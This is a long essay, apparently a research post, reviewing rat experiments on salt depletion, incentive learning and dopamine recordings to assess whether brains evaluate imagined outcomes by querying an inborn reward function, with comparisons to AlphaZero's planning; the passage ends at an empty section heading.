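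This is a strong objection to the idea that a brain can query the worth of any outcome, but the salt experiment requires much less. The rat really is short of sodium, so it only has to imagine the taste. Byrnes himself, in reply to a comment on the post, described the circuitry that monitors the body's salt as "not that complicated". A brain might therefore be able to make a few simple queries about basic needs, even if it can't make them about everything.

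Byrnes also asks how a brain could get its inborn reward circuits to evaluate an imagined outcome. What a rat learns about levers and salt may be stored in a form that those circuits cannot read, just as the rules of chess cannot be used to score one of MuZero's hidden states.

One reader suggested an answer based on how they order dinner. They imagine several dishes, notice which seems most appetising and order it. Perhaps the cortex sends imagined sensations to the regions below it and gets a hypothetical reward back. That return signal would seem to need to be separate from real reward, since otherwise an animal could reward itself just by imagining food.

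Byrnes replied that a single signal might be enough. The brain could give a reward as the expectation of salt grows and take the same amount away as the expectation fades. If imagining salt brings +1 and dropping the idea brings −1, the total is 0. The reader then noticed that the animal would gain nothing by daydreaming, but could still use the size of the first signal to learn how good salt would be.

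Their exchange shows that a query could work without a separate channel, but not that brains contain such a mechanism. In 2022 Byrnes wrote that his account of rising and falling expectation was probably wrong for the salt experiment, though he still thought it was right in other contexts. The dinner example is also weak evidence for a query, because people have usually eaten the dishes they choose between, or similar ones, and could rely on a learned reward model. Byrnes prefers to explain the salt experiment by an inborn circuit, which would respond with a real signal rather than answer a hypothetical question.

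He sees good evidence that the brain chooses thoughts and actions using learned values, which are reward predictions it updates by temporal-difference learning. His remaining objection is that he could not see how a brain with that system could also choose by querying the true reward function.

AlphaZero combines learned values with queries about what an imagined outcome would be worth. Prediction errors train its value network, and the rules score any finished game that its search reaches. Suppose four simulations have tried a certain move. Three stopped at unfinished positions, which the network valued at 0.25 each, and the fourth ended in a win, which the rules scored as 1. The average of the three learned values and the one queried score is (3 × 0.25 + 1) / 4, or about 0.44.

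Silver and colleagues trained the network on the final results of games, which is not quite the temporal-difference learning that Byrnes had in mind. Tamassia and Böhmer used a closer version, in which agents corrected each value using the next two rewards plus the network's own estimate for the position that followed, a form of bootstrapping. The agents also planned with a model that supplied the reward for reaching the goal.

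*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes positions in which AlphaZero's move probabilities favoured a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. AlphaZero still reached optimal performance in those experiments when it used search, but its performance dropped considerably when it chose from the move probabilities alone.

The objection from learned values is therefore the weakest of the three. Evidence that a brain learns from prediction errors does not rule out reward queries, because AlphaZero does both. But AlphaZero avoids the other two objections only because programmers gave it a reward function that is simple to run and accepts any position on the board. If evolution had given rats something similar for salt, a change in the body should immediately change how they respond to cues for outcomes they can foresee, while previously learned values would still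 guide them where they could not foresee the outcome.

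## Experiments in which a cue for salt became attractive at once

Dayan and Berridge list eight studies, the oldest from 1968, in which sodium-depleted rats returned to, worked for or drank things they had learned to associate with salt. The cues in those studies had meant little to the rats during training. Robinson and Berridge wanted to know whether depletion could also reverse a strong dislike.

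### Training with three levers

The researchers first implanted a thin tube in the mouth of each of 12 female rats, because rats will not usually drink very salty water voluntarily. They then trained the rats with three levers:

- The salt lever came out of the wall with its own sound and stayed out for eight seconds. As it withdrew, a 9% salt solution (1.5 M) squirted into the rat's mouth.
- The sucrose lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, and a 17% sugar solution followed.
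- The control lever predicted nothing.

Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sucrose lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared. The rats ignored the control lever.

The researchers tested the rats in their normal state on day 11. They then injected them with furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and deoxycorticosterone, a hormone that acts on the brain much like the body's own salt-retaining hormone. These injections produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. On day 13, the rats saw the levers again, at first without any liquid.

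### The first encounter after depletion

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and from then on they all stayed within 8 cm of it. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever came out.

Robinson and Berridge report that the rats pressed the salt lever over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. That figure is less precise than it seems, because rats that had been avoiding the lever would hardly have pressed it before, so the change from avoidance to approach is more informative.

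The rats' faces changed too. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something pleasant, and they gape and shake their heads when they taste something disgusting. Before the injections, the salt lever alone had made the rats gape. On day 13, over 80% of the rats reacted as if to a pleasant taste towards the end of the time the lever was present, although no liquid followed. This suggests that they expected a pleasant taste and were not simply interested in the lever.

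Later the same day, the researchers again delivered salt after its lever appeared. The rats made 40 times as many pleasant-taste movements to the salt as on any previous day, and less than half as many disgusted ones. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. The rats had already changed their behavior toward the lever before this taste, whereas a learner that had to taste the salt to discover its new value would have changed only afterward.

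As a further check, the researchers gave the rats a bottle of 3% salt solution overnight. The rats drank an average of 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Robinson and Berridge call this a 775% increase, but it is about 7.7 times as much, or an increase of 674%. If they calculated the figure for lever pressing in the same way, "over 1,000% more" means over ten times as much.

The rats' salt intake returned to normal over the next two to five days. On day 18, Robinson and Berridge showed them the lever again without salt, and the rats partly went back to avoiding it. They had enjoyed the 9% solution the last time they tasted it, so a learner guided only by that memory would have kept approaching the lever. The rats' response therefore depended on their current need for sodium as well as on what they had learned.

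The return to avoidance may have been only partial because the rats had now had some good experiences of the salt as well as bad ones. They had also seen the lever several times without any salt, which would weaken their expectation of something unpleasant.

### What the other two levers rule out

Depletion might have made the rats more eager in general without changing what they expected from the salt lever. The other two levers provide a test of this. Suppose that before the injections the salt lever was worth −1 to a rat, the sucrose lever +1 and the control lever 0. The table shows how different effects of depletion would change these values.

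| Effect of depletion | Salt lever | Sucrose lever | Control lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every value | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Doubles every value | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Makes only salt good | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| What the rats did | Approached | Approached as before | Ignored |

If depletion had added the same amount to every value, the rats would have approached the control lever too. If it had multiplied every value, they would have avoided the salt lever even more. Only a change specific to salt matches what they did with all three levers.

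The control lever is the more useful comparison for detecting a general increase in eagerness. The rats already approached and nibbled the sucrose lever often before the injections, so there may have been little room for an increase. They hardly ever approached the control lever, so even a small increase would have been noticeable.

The lever experiments don't show whether depletion reverses every dislike, but experiments with flavors provide some evidence that it doesn't. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes studies in which rats had drunk salt mixed with a sour, bitter or other distinctive flavor. When the rats became depleted, they sought out and drank the flavor that had accompanied salt, even though it no longer contained any and they had never tasted salt while depleted. If depletion had removed all their dislikes, they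 should have been just as willing to drink an unpleasant flavor that had never accompanied salt, but they were selective.

### Places where rats had drunk salt

Other researchers have used a place as the cue. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), Stouffer and White let rats drink a salt solution in one compartment of a box and water in the other, on alternate days. They then removed the liquids and let the rats choose where to spend their time. Sodium-depleted rats preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt, while rats with enough sodium preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the researchers switched which group was sodium-depleted, the preferences switched too.

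Stouffer (2006) adds, in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, that the compartments looked, felt and smelled different, and that he turned the whole box around between training trials so that the rats could not rely on landmarks in the room. He describes the rats' learning as latent, which means that they picked up neutral information that did not affect their behavior at first but became useful later. His example is a person who walks past a Peruvian restaurant without stopping, and remembers where it is weeks later when a friend suggests Peruvian food.

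Unlike the restaurant, the salt in this experiment had probably been rewarding, because the rats were thirsty during training and Stouffer chose a salt solution that they liked as much as water. These rats therefore did not have to overcome disgust, and salt was not strictly a never-rewarded goal for them. But their past rewards do not explain the change in preference, because rats with enough sodium preferred the water compartment after the same training.

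Stouffer also trained some rats while they were short of sodium, so that salt was rewarding from the start. These rats also came to prefer the salt compartment, but their preference depended on partly different brain circuits. Latent learning about salt is therefore probably not just a weak form of learning from reward.

Chang and Smith (2018), in *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)*, describe a similar experiment at Dartmouth College with a stronger, 3% salt solution. Over eight days, rats learned that one room of a chamber contained salt water and another contained sugar water, each with its own fruit flavor. They drank more of the sugar water. The researchers then gave them furosemide and a sodium-free diet, and two days later tested them with the same flavored drinks, without the salt or sugar.

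The 19 control rats, whose brains the researchers had not manipulated, spent more time in the salt room and less in the sugar room than they had in an identical test before depletion. The drop does not necessarily mean that they had lost interest in sugar, because more time in one room leaves less for the others.

The result shows that the effect does not depend on a lever or on one laboratory's procedure, but the support is not fully independent because Smith had worked with Berridge on earlier studies. It also does not test the most striking part of the lever experiment, because the rats in the chamber had chosen to drink the salt water during training and so cannot have found it as repulsive as the squirts of 9% solution.

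Some experiments on sodium-depleted rats had no cue specific to salt. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, for example, the same tone came before sucrose on three-quarters of the trials and before salt on the rest. The rats could not tell from the tone which they would get, so their response to it cannot show whether a cue for salt had become attractive.

### A small sample and a sucrose lever

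Twelve rats is a small sample, and some of the statistical tests seem to include only nine or ten of them. This matters less for the main result, because almost every rat switched from avoiding the salt lever to approaching it. Byrnes cited the size and consistency of the change as one reason to trust the experiment.

The small sample matters more for the comparisons in which the researchers found no change. With so few rats, they could have missed a modest increase in interest in the sucrose or control lever, but probably not one large enough to explain the rush to the salt lever.

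Another possible problem is that the rats had already learned to nibble a lever. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sucrose lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. This could explain why the rats showed their interest in salt by nibbling a lever, but not why they nibbled the salt lever and ignored the control lever.

The control lever does not remove this problem entirely, though. The salt and sucrose levers both came before a squirt of liquid and the control lever did not, so a rat in an unfamiliar state might extend its liking for the sucrose lever to the salt lever but not to the control lever. A cue for a bitter taste would test this possibility too, as would repeating the experiment without the sucrose lever.

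The experiments with places and flavors make this kind of carry-over less likely as a general explanation. Stouffer and White's rats chose between salt and plain water, so no sweet cue's appeal could have spread to the salt compartment.

### Mild shortages earlier in life

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggested that the rats in the lever experiment had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and that some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. They might have learned that salty food is a little better when they were short of salt, and generalised this to very salty water when they were severely depleted. The attraction would then come from past reward.

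This explanation is possible, but the rats would have to generalise far beyond their experience. Suppose that their food was a twentieth as salty as the squirts, that their earlier shortages were a tenth as severe as the one the injections produced, and that a rat assumes the benefit of salt grows in proportion to both saltiness and shortage. On the test day, the rat would then predict a benefit 20 × 10 = 200 times the one it noticed in its food. If the squirts were worth −1 before depletion, a benefit of just over 0.005 from the food would make the salt lever attractive.

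So the earlier benefit could be tiny, but the rat would have to detect it and estimate it accurately, because any error would also be multiplied by 200. Rats with slightly different histories should then have behaved differently on the test day, some approaching the salt lever and others still avoiding it. But nearly all of them approached it. This is evidence against the explanation, but not proof, because rats with very similar upbringings could share the same bias.

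The rats' experience of food could also have taught them the opposite lesson, that more salt tastes worse. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* includes data from rats that could choose between salted and unsalted food. Rats with enough sodium took 37% of their food from the salted dish when it contained 0.5% salt, but only 4% when it contained 8%. Sodium-depleted rats took 78% and 60%, respectively.

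This kind of depletion is severe. The same review reports that aldosterone, the body's main salt-retaining hormone, rose from 220 to 1,050 picograms per millilitre of blood plasma in the 24 hours after an injection of furosemide. The occasional slight shortages that Byrnes has in mind would presumably raise it much less.

According to *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, rats drink more strong salt water after several rounds of salt depletion, and a single day of drinking salt water can change a rat's salt appetite for a long time. These findings concern how much salt a rat drinks, and do not show that a rat needs earlier shortages before a cue for salt can attract it.

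A direct test would compare rats that had always had plenty of sodium with rats that had eaten salty food during mild shortages. If generalisation explains the result, only the rats with earlier shortages should approach the salt lever when they are first severely depleted of sodium. Byrnes thinks the hypothesis is worth checking, but he still prefers to explain the result by an inborn circuit.

### Attraction to a cue and pursuit of an outcome

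Byrnes's 2020 post described the rats' rush to the lever as a plan to get salt. He corrected this in 2022, noting that the lever never did anything, so nibbling it was pointless. In his 2024 post he called the lever a "stick", because people usually expect pulling a lever to do something.

An animal pursues an outcome when it acts to bring it about. It is attracted to a cue when it approaches the cue regardless of what this achieves. An experimenter can distinguish the two by making the approach prevent the outcome. An animal pursuing the outcome should learn to stay back, while one attracted to the cue may keep approaching and lose the outcome. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have kept approaching the sucrose lever even if this had reduced how much sucrose they received.

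Outside the laboratory, attraction to a cue usually helps an animal get what it needs. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that elephants in Kenya chew salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain. An elephant that is simply drawn to the smoke will reach the salt as surely as one that plans the journey.

In Byrnes's corrected account of the rats' behavior, the lever appears and the rat pays attention to it. The rat's brain then registers that something very good is about to happen, which gives the rat a burst of energy for whatever it already has in mind. Because the rat is thinking about the lever, it runs over and nibbles the lever. Such a burst would normally be useful, because good things tend to follow from what an animal is doing at the time.

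On Byrnes's account, rats with something else in mind should act differently. In standard experiments, where a lever signals that food will drop into a dish, some rats go to the lever and others go to the dish. Robinson and Berridge had screened most of their rats for this difference before the experiment, and both kinds went to the salt lever. This result does not count against Byrnes's account, because the salt came through a tube and there was no dish to go to.

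Robinson and Berridge put more emphasis on the lever itself, which they say became a "motivational magnet". They also argue that the rats' behavior differs from an attempt to relieve the discomfort of a sodium shortage. A rat that wanted only relief would have no reason to gnaw a piece of metal that had never provided any. Both accounts treat the rats' approach as a Pavlovian response, and neither requires that the rats believed the lever would give them salt.

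The lever experiment therefore shows that rats can revalue a cue for salt before tasting salt in their new state, but not that they can choose an action in order to get salt.

The experiments with places come closer to showing this, because a rat had to walk to the place where it had drunk salt water. In Chang and Smith's chamber, the rats started each training session in a middle room and went to the salt water themselves. When they returned to the salt room after depletion, they may have been looking for salt. The sight of the room may also have attracted them in the same way as the lever, and the time they spent there fits either explanation. A clearer test would use an action, such as pressing a lever, whose only advantage over the alternatives is that it brings salt.

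## Experiments in which rats had to act to get the outcome

To test whether a rat acts for the sake of an outcome, an experimenter must make the outcome depend on the action. Psychologists did this with food long before they tried it with salt. In the best-known early experiment, the rats already knew that food was good and only had to learn how to reach it.

### Learning a maze before finding food in it

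Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) put hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every time and gradually made fewer wrong turns. Another group never found food and improved much less. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start.

The third group must have learned a lot about the maze while there was no food in it. This is latent learning, which Stouffer later studied with salt. Some psychologists suspected that the maze had rewarded the rats in some other way, but latent learning also occurs in experiments that control for this.

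A simple temporal-difference learner could not improve so fast. After its first run that ends in food, only the last junction has gained any value. Each further run carries the value back by one junction, so the value would take about 14 runs to reach the first junction. An ordinary model-based learner can learn the transition function T during the first ten days. After one meal, it also learns that R is high at the end of the maze, and it can then plan the whole route.

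Hungry rats have eaten food all their lives, so food in a maze is a goal that has been rewarded before. Changing the rats' bodily state makes the problem harder. Dayan and Berridge describe an experiment by Thistlethwaite (1952) in which rats learned to go to the water in a maze they had only ever run while thirsty. When the rats were hungry instead, they kept going to the water and ignored food elsewhere in the maze. They switched to the food after eating it there while hungry.

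### Sugar water for a thirsty rat

Tolman argued that an animal in a new bodily state needs incentive learning, or retasting. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes how Dickinson and Dawson tested this idea in the late 1980s. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action produced sugar water and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested the lever in extinction.

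When thirsty, the rats pressed more for sugar water than for dry pellets only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. Without that experience, they pressed about as much whichever of the two the lever had produced, even though sugar water should be worth more to a thirsty rat.

A planner with a learned reward model would do the same. Suppose that sugar water is worth 1 to a rat whether it is hungry or thirsty, but that pellets are worth 1 when it is hungry and 0.2 when it is thirsty. After training while hungry, the planner estimates both at 1. If it uses these estimates when thirsty, it has no preference between the two actions. It also has no preference if it keeps separate estimates for thirst, because both are still at their starting value of 0. Consuming both while thirsty gives it the correct estimates, so it then favors the action that produces sugar water. A planner that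 could make reward queries would have favored that action before consuming either one while thirsty.

Lopez and colleagues then tested what happens when rats become less thirsty. They used 32 rats in two experiments that differed only in the drink. One used a lemon-flavored solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate made from starch, and the other used sugar water with bitter quinine.

For six days the rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half tried the drink on their thirsty days and half on the days with free water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the extinction test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked.

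The table compares the rats' pressing with what three kinds of learner would do. The percentages are the number of presses in the test relative to the number in the last training session.

| State during the test | Earlier tried the drink when | Planner with learned reward model | Planner with reward queries | Model-free learner | Rats' pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | Low | Low | High | 40% |
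| Not thirsty | Thirsty | High | Low | High | 107% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | High | High | High | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | High | High | High | 53% |

Only the planner with a learned reward model fits the pattern. A model-free learner cannot explain the first row, because the rats first tried the drink in a different room with no lever, so the experience could not have changed a stored value for pressing. A planner with reward queries cannot explain the second row, because its queries would have returned the drink's new, lower value.

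Each group had only eight rats. The first group pressed reliably less than the others, but the difference between 107% and the thirsty groups' percentages could be due to chance.

The prediction in the second row assumes that a planner with no memory of the drink in its present state uses its memory from another state. A planner that started again from a value of 0 would have had no reason to press. The rats seem to have carried the old value over.

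When the lever produced the drink again in a later session, the rats that were not thirsty pressed at 71% and 77% of their training rate, compared with 85% and 96% for the thirsty rats. The drink was therefore less rewarding to a rat that was not thirsty, but the rats in the second row had pressed as if it were still worth as much as before.

The room in this experiment also predicted the drink, so rats that remembered the drink as unexciting might have become less active there without thinking about what the lever did. Lopez and colleagues ruled this out by training another 36 rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for the other. Each rat had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not.

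When these rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that produced the drink they had tried while not thirsty. The room predicted both drinks, so a general loss of interest would have affected both actions. The difference between the two actions is good evidence that the rats used what they knew about each action's outcome, including how much they had liked it when not thirsty.

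### Pressing a lever and opening a flap

Balleine (1992) found the same pattern with hunger. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then let some of them eat freely. These rats pressed as much as the rats that were still hungry, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full.

To get a pellet, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a flap in front of the food. A change in hunger affected flap opening without the experience that was needed for it to affect lever pressing. Rats trained while hungry and now full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

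A planner with a single estimate of the pellet's value could not behave like this. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the lever is worth 0.9 times as much as opening the flap, however much the pellet is worth, so if the pellet loses its value, both actions should lose theirs. The rats' current hunger must have affected flap opening in a way that did not extend back to lever pressing.

The flap may have smelled of food, which could have helped a full rat lose interest. But in 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and two colleagues studied sequences of actions more systematically, and found that whether rats had experienced the food in their new state mattered less for the action closest to the food.

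Dayan and Berridge point out a similar pattern in Pavlovian experiments. When an outcome's value changes, animals immediately change how they respond to a cue that comes directly before the outcome. Their response to a cue they have learned about only through another cue changes less.

Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt sick only when he came close enough to see it, and he gagged when he tasted it. An anecdote is weak evidence, but this one shows how a person can set out to get something they would no longer enjoy.

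### Cases in which rats did not need to taste the outcome

Shipley and Colwill (1996) could not reproduce the result with hungry rats that became thirsty. Their rats favored the action that produced sugar water even though they had never drunk it while thirsty. Shipley and Colwill used more dilute sugar water than Dickinson and Balleine, who found the same preference when they used a more dilute solution.

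Dickinson and Balleine's explanation, that the rats generalised from drinking plain water while thirsty, fits a learned reward model. If their explanation is right, the more sugar the experimenter adds, the more the rats should need experience with the sugar water. Rats that have never drunk plain water should need that experience even when the sugar water is dilute.

Another experiment made the opposite change, from thirst to hunger. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for salt water. Rats that then became hungry pressed the lever more in extinction if it had produced sugar water than if it had produced salt water. Rats that were still thirsty showed no preference. The rats had learned both actions in the same place, so the difference cannot come from a general liking for the place.

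The rats may have learned that sugar is worth more to them when they are hungry, although the obvious explanation is that they can tell this without learning it. Rats that are short of water eat less dry food, so these rats may have been partly hungry during training. If so, they had already drunk sugar water in something like the new state. They had also eaten other food while hungry, and may have generalised from it.

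### Working for salt

Salt is a stricter test than food or sugar water. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes three experiments by Wolf's students and colleagues, each giving stronger evidence than the last.

In the first experiment, Handal gave sodium-depleted rats salt solutions to drink for the first time. The rats began licking vigorously within seconds of tasting them, even solutions that rats normally avoid. They hardly licked solutions of potassium or calcium. Their liking for salt during depletion therefore did not depend on learning that it made them feel better. But the rats had tasted the salt, so the experiment does not show whether a rat can know the value of salt before tasting it.

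In the second experiment, Quartermain, Miller and Wolf taught rats to press a bar for water. They then depleted the rats of sodium and replaced the water with a mild salt solution. The rats pressed at a high rate within ten minutes, and those with a more severe shortage pressed more. Spector argues that this makes salt appetite more than a reflex, because the rats performed an arbitrary action to get salt. But an ordinary reinforcement learner could behave the same way, because the salt would reward its first few presses.

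Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968) removed the taste of salt from the test. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink:

- three groups received solutions of different sodium salts
- one group received potassium chloride solution
- one group received calcium chloride solution
- one group received plain water.

The researchers then made all six groups sodium-deficient, gave them free access to water, and tested them in extinction. The three sodium groups pressed two to three times as much as the others. Two other groups, which had trained with sodium chloride or water, took the same test without being made deficient. They pressed no more than the deficient rats that had never received sodium.

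The increase therefore required both a sodium shortage and earlier experience of sodium, but the rats did not need to have tasted sodium while short of it. Spector concludes that the rats remembered how they had obtained sodium, and that an inborn link connects the shortage to the taste of sodium.

As in the experiments with salt compartments, the rats were thirsty during training, so salt water was not strictly a never-rewarded goal. Instrumental experiments usually have this limitation, because a rat will not keep pressing a lever for something it finds disgusting. But the rats trained with potassium solution also got water, and they did not press more during depletion, so past reward does not explain the difference between the groups.

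### Pressing more when the lever had not produced salt

The rats in the sodium groups may have pressed because they expected the lever to bring salt, or because the test chamber itself, where they had tasted salt many times, excited them.

Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) distinguished between these possibilities by changing what the lever produced. For some rats, pressing the lever produced salt water, and plain water arrived from time to time regardless of what they did. For others, pressing produced plain water, and salt water arrived regardless. Both groups received the two liquids equally often.

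Suppose salt water is worth 1 to a depleted rat and plain water is worth 0, since the rat is no longer thirsty. A planner using these values would value pressing at 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so only the first group should press more. But when the researchers depleted the rats and tested them in extinction, both groups pressed about the same amount. Pressing still depended on the rats' need for sodium and on how often they had tasted salt in the chamber. Dickinson re-examined the question in 1986 and again found that rats pressed more during depletion whether or not the lever had produced the salt.

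If the rats had been following a plan to get salt, their pressing should have depended on what the lever had produced. A better explanation is that the chamber reminded them of salt, which excited them, and they pressed the lever because it was a familiar thing to do. The preference for salt compartments in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* may have a similar cause.

Dickinson and Nicholas found further evidence by comparing two training schedules. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets a reward after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more rewards. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster makes little difference. In earlier experiments, rats trained on an interval schedule kept pressing for an outcome after it had become associated with illness.

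The difference between rats trained with sodium and rats trained with potassium was about the same on both schedules. If the effect of salt depended on the rats' knowledge of what pressing achieved, it might also have been weaker after interval training, whereas excitement caused by the chamber would not depend on the schedule.

These experiments provide no evidence that the rats planned for salt, so the increase in pressing is closer to the Pavlovian result with the salt lever than it first appears. The experiments do not rule out planning, however, because the effect of the chamber may have been strong enough to hide a small effect of the lever.

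Excitement caused by the chamber would also be hard to detect in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment. Their rats had received both sugar water and pellets in the same chamber, so excitement about sugar water should have increased pressing whether the lever had produced sugar water or pellets, and comparing the two outcomes could not reveal it.

Another experiment avoided this problem by training rats with only one outcome each. The rats, which were neither hungry nor thirsty, learned to press for either sugar water or sugar pellets. When they later became thirsty, neither group pressed more in extinction, although the rats drank more sugar water when it was freely available. So a chamber associated with sugar water did not affect thirsty rats the way a chamber associated with salt affects salt-depleted rats. But these rats had trained for much longer than usual, which may have made their pressing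 more habitual.

### Why the results differ

The time between an action and its outcome might explain some of these differences. In the salt-cue experiment, salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the rats that pressed for sugar water had to walk to a flap and open it before they could drink. Balleine's result is the best evidence for this explanation, because hunger immediately affected the action next to the food but affected the more distant action only after further experience. Delay is also central to Byrnes's account of the split.

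But delay alone cannot explain why rats pressed for dilute sugar water they had never drunk while thirsty, or why they favored sugar water when they first became hungry, because those actions were just as far from the outcome. Generalisation from earlier experience could explain both cases, but anyone who favors delay as an explanation would need to show that generalisation did explain them.

The type of outcome might matter instead. According to Spector, rats can tell sodium salts from other salts by taste, except those of lithium, and sodium depletion doesn't increase their licking when a drug blocks a sodium channel in their taste cells. An inborn rule that makes the taste of sodium attractive during a shortage would therefore lead rats to the right substance. A strong sweet taste gives a rat much less information about whether a drink will relieve thirst.

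This would explain why a salty chamber excites salt-depleted rats while a chamber associated with sugar water does not excite thirsty ones. It would not explain Balleine's result, because the lever and the flap in that experiment led to the same pellets.

A third possibility, which Dayan and Berridge consider, is that instrumental planning relies on memories of how good an outcome was, while Pavlovian evaluation can take the body's present state into account without such memories. Balleine's result may be consistent with this, even though opening the flap was an action the rat had to perform to get food. The food was always behind the flap, so the flap was also a cue for food, and a hungry rat may have been drawn to it as depleted rats were drawn to the salt lever.

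Dayan and Berridge also suggest that the brain may have only one planner. Instrumental predictions have an extra source of uncertainty, which is whether the action will produce the outcome. Daw and colleagues proposed that the planner and the habit system compete, with the more certain one controlling behavior. If so, a change in bodily state could leave habit in control of the rat's actions until the rat tasted the outcome, while the planner still controlled its responses to cues.

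This proposal is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. The rats had alternated between thirst and free access to water for six days, so they were used to not being thirsty. They would have to have been uncertain about how much that particular drink was worth when they were not thirsty. That is possible, but the proposal is then hard to distinguish from the simpler view that the rats had no correct estimate of the drink's worth.

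### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to vary the delay and the outcome while still requiring the rats to act to get the outcome. Rats could learn to push a rod left for one liquid and right for another. Because both actions involve the same rod, attraction to the rod would not favor either direction. The liquids could come through a tube in the rat's mouth, so there would be no flap or dish to approach.

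Half the rats would train while thirsty, earning a sodium solution for pushing in one direction and a potassium solution for pushing in the other, at strengths they liked equally. The rest would train while hungry, earning strong sugar water for one direction and vegetable oil, which contains no water, for the other. In each group, the liquid would arrive immediately after the push for half the rats and eight seconds later for the rest.

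The experimenter would then deplete the first group of sodium while giving them free access to water, and make the second group thirsty but not hungry. The first test for both groups would be in extinction. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the rats will favor the direction that previously brought the liquid they now need.

| Explanation | Salt, no delay | Salt, 8 seconds | Sugar water, no delay | Sugar water, 8 seconds |
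|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Type of outcome | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Type of procedure | No | No | No | No |

If delay and outcome both matter, the rats might prefer salt only if it had arrived immediately. Excitement from the chamber would increase pushing in both directions, so the experimenter would have to measure the difference in pushes between the two directions rather than the total.

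The results would be easier to interpret with another group of rats that tasted the liquids in the new bodily state before the test. If even this group showed no preference, the rats might not have learned which direction produced which liquid.

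## What recordings of the brain add

When a sodium-depleted rat rushes to the salt lever, an observer sees only the result of whatever happened in its brain. Recordings can show what happened earlier, including whether the brain's response to a cue changes before the animal has tasted the outcome in its new bodily state or only afterwards.

Most of these recordings come from a few connected regions deep in the brain. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, which sends much of its output to the ventral pallidum. Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues (2017) explain in *Model-based predictions for dopamine* that brief rises and dips in dopamine closely resemble the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning.

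If dopamine does report prediction errors, the learners in the worked example should produce different signals on their first depleted trial. The lever comes out without warning, so the error at that moment is the lever's value. If salt then follows and gives a reward of +1, the error at the taste is 1 minus the lever's value. Ignoring the discount for delay, the errors are:

| What the learner expects from the salt lever | Error at the lever | Error at the taste |
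|---|---|---|
| Something bad, as in training | −0.995 | +1.995 |
| Nothing, because it has no experience of depletion | 0 | +1 |
| Something good | +1 | 0 |

The learners that did not predict the change respond most strongly to the taste. A strong response to the taste of salt is therefore no evidence that an animal knew salt had become good. A positive response to the cue before the animal has tasted salt while depleted would be better evidence.

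### Brain activity after the salt lever appeared

Robinson and Berridge looked for such a response in 21 rats that were not part of their behavioral test. They measured Fos, a protein that many neurons make after they have been active. The rats were in one of four conditions:

- depleted of sodium and shown the salt lever without salt
- depleted and given a 3% salt solution to taste
- depleted, with neither the lever nor salt
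- in their normal state.

Fos rose most in the rats that saw the lever while depleted. In the front half of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, it was 1,700% higher than in the normal rats. It rose by over 600% in the front half of the ventral pallidum and by over 450% in the ventral tegmental area. This activity followed the cue, and these rats had not tasted salt while depleted.

Tasting salt had a smaller effect, raising Fos by over 550% in the same part of the accumbens and over 262% in the same part of the ventral pallidum. The high activity in the first group therefore did not depend on rediscovering the taste. In the core of the accumbens, however, depletion alone raised Fos by over 500%, so much of the activity there may have been unrelated to the lever.

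The exact percentages deserve little weight, because there were only about five rats per condition and the paper's discussion describes the largest increases as tenfold, which doesn't match 1,700%. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that many researchers associate with planning, was over 333% but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.111).

Robinson and Berridge attribute the high activity to a special combination of lever and depletion, but none of their four conditions, as they describe them, showed the salt lever to rats with enough sodium. If depletion added 3 units of activity and the lever added 4 whether or not a rat was depleted, depleted rats that saw the lever would have the highest total, 7, even if the lever meant the same to them as before. A fifth group that saw the lever while they had enough sodium would have tested this possibility.

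Fos also builds up slowly, so it gives one total for the whole session. Some of that total may have come from rushing to the lever and gnawing it, which would make that part a result of the attraction rather than its cause.

### Neurons that responded to a sound

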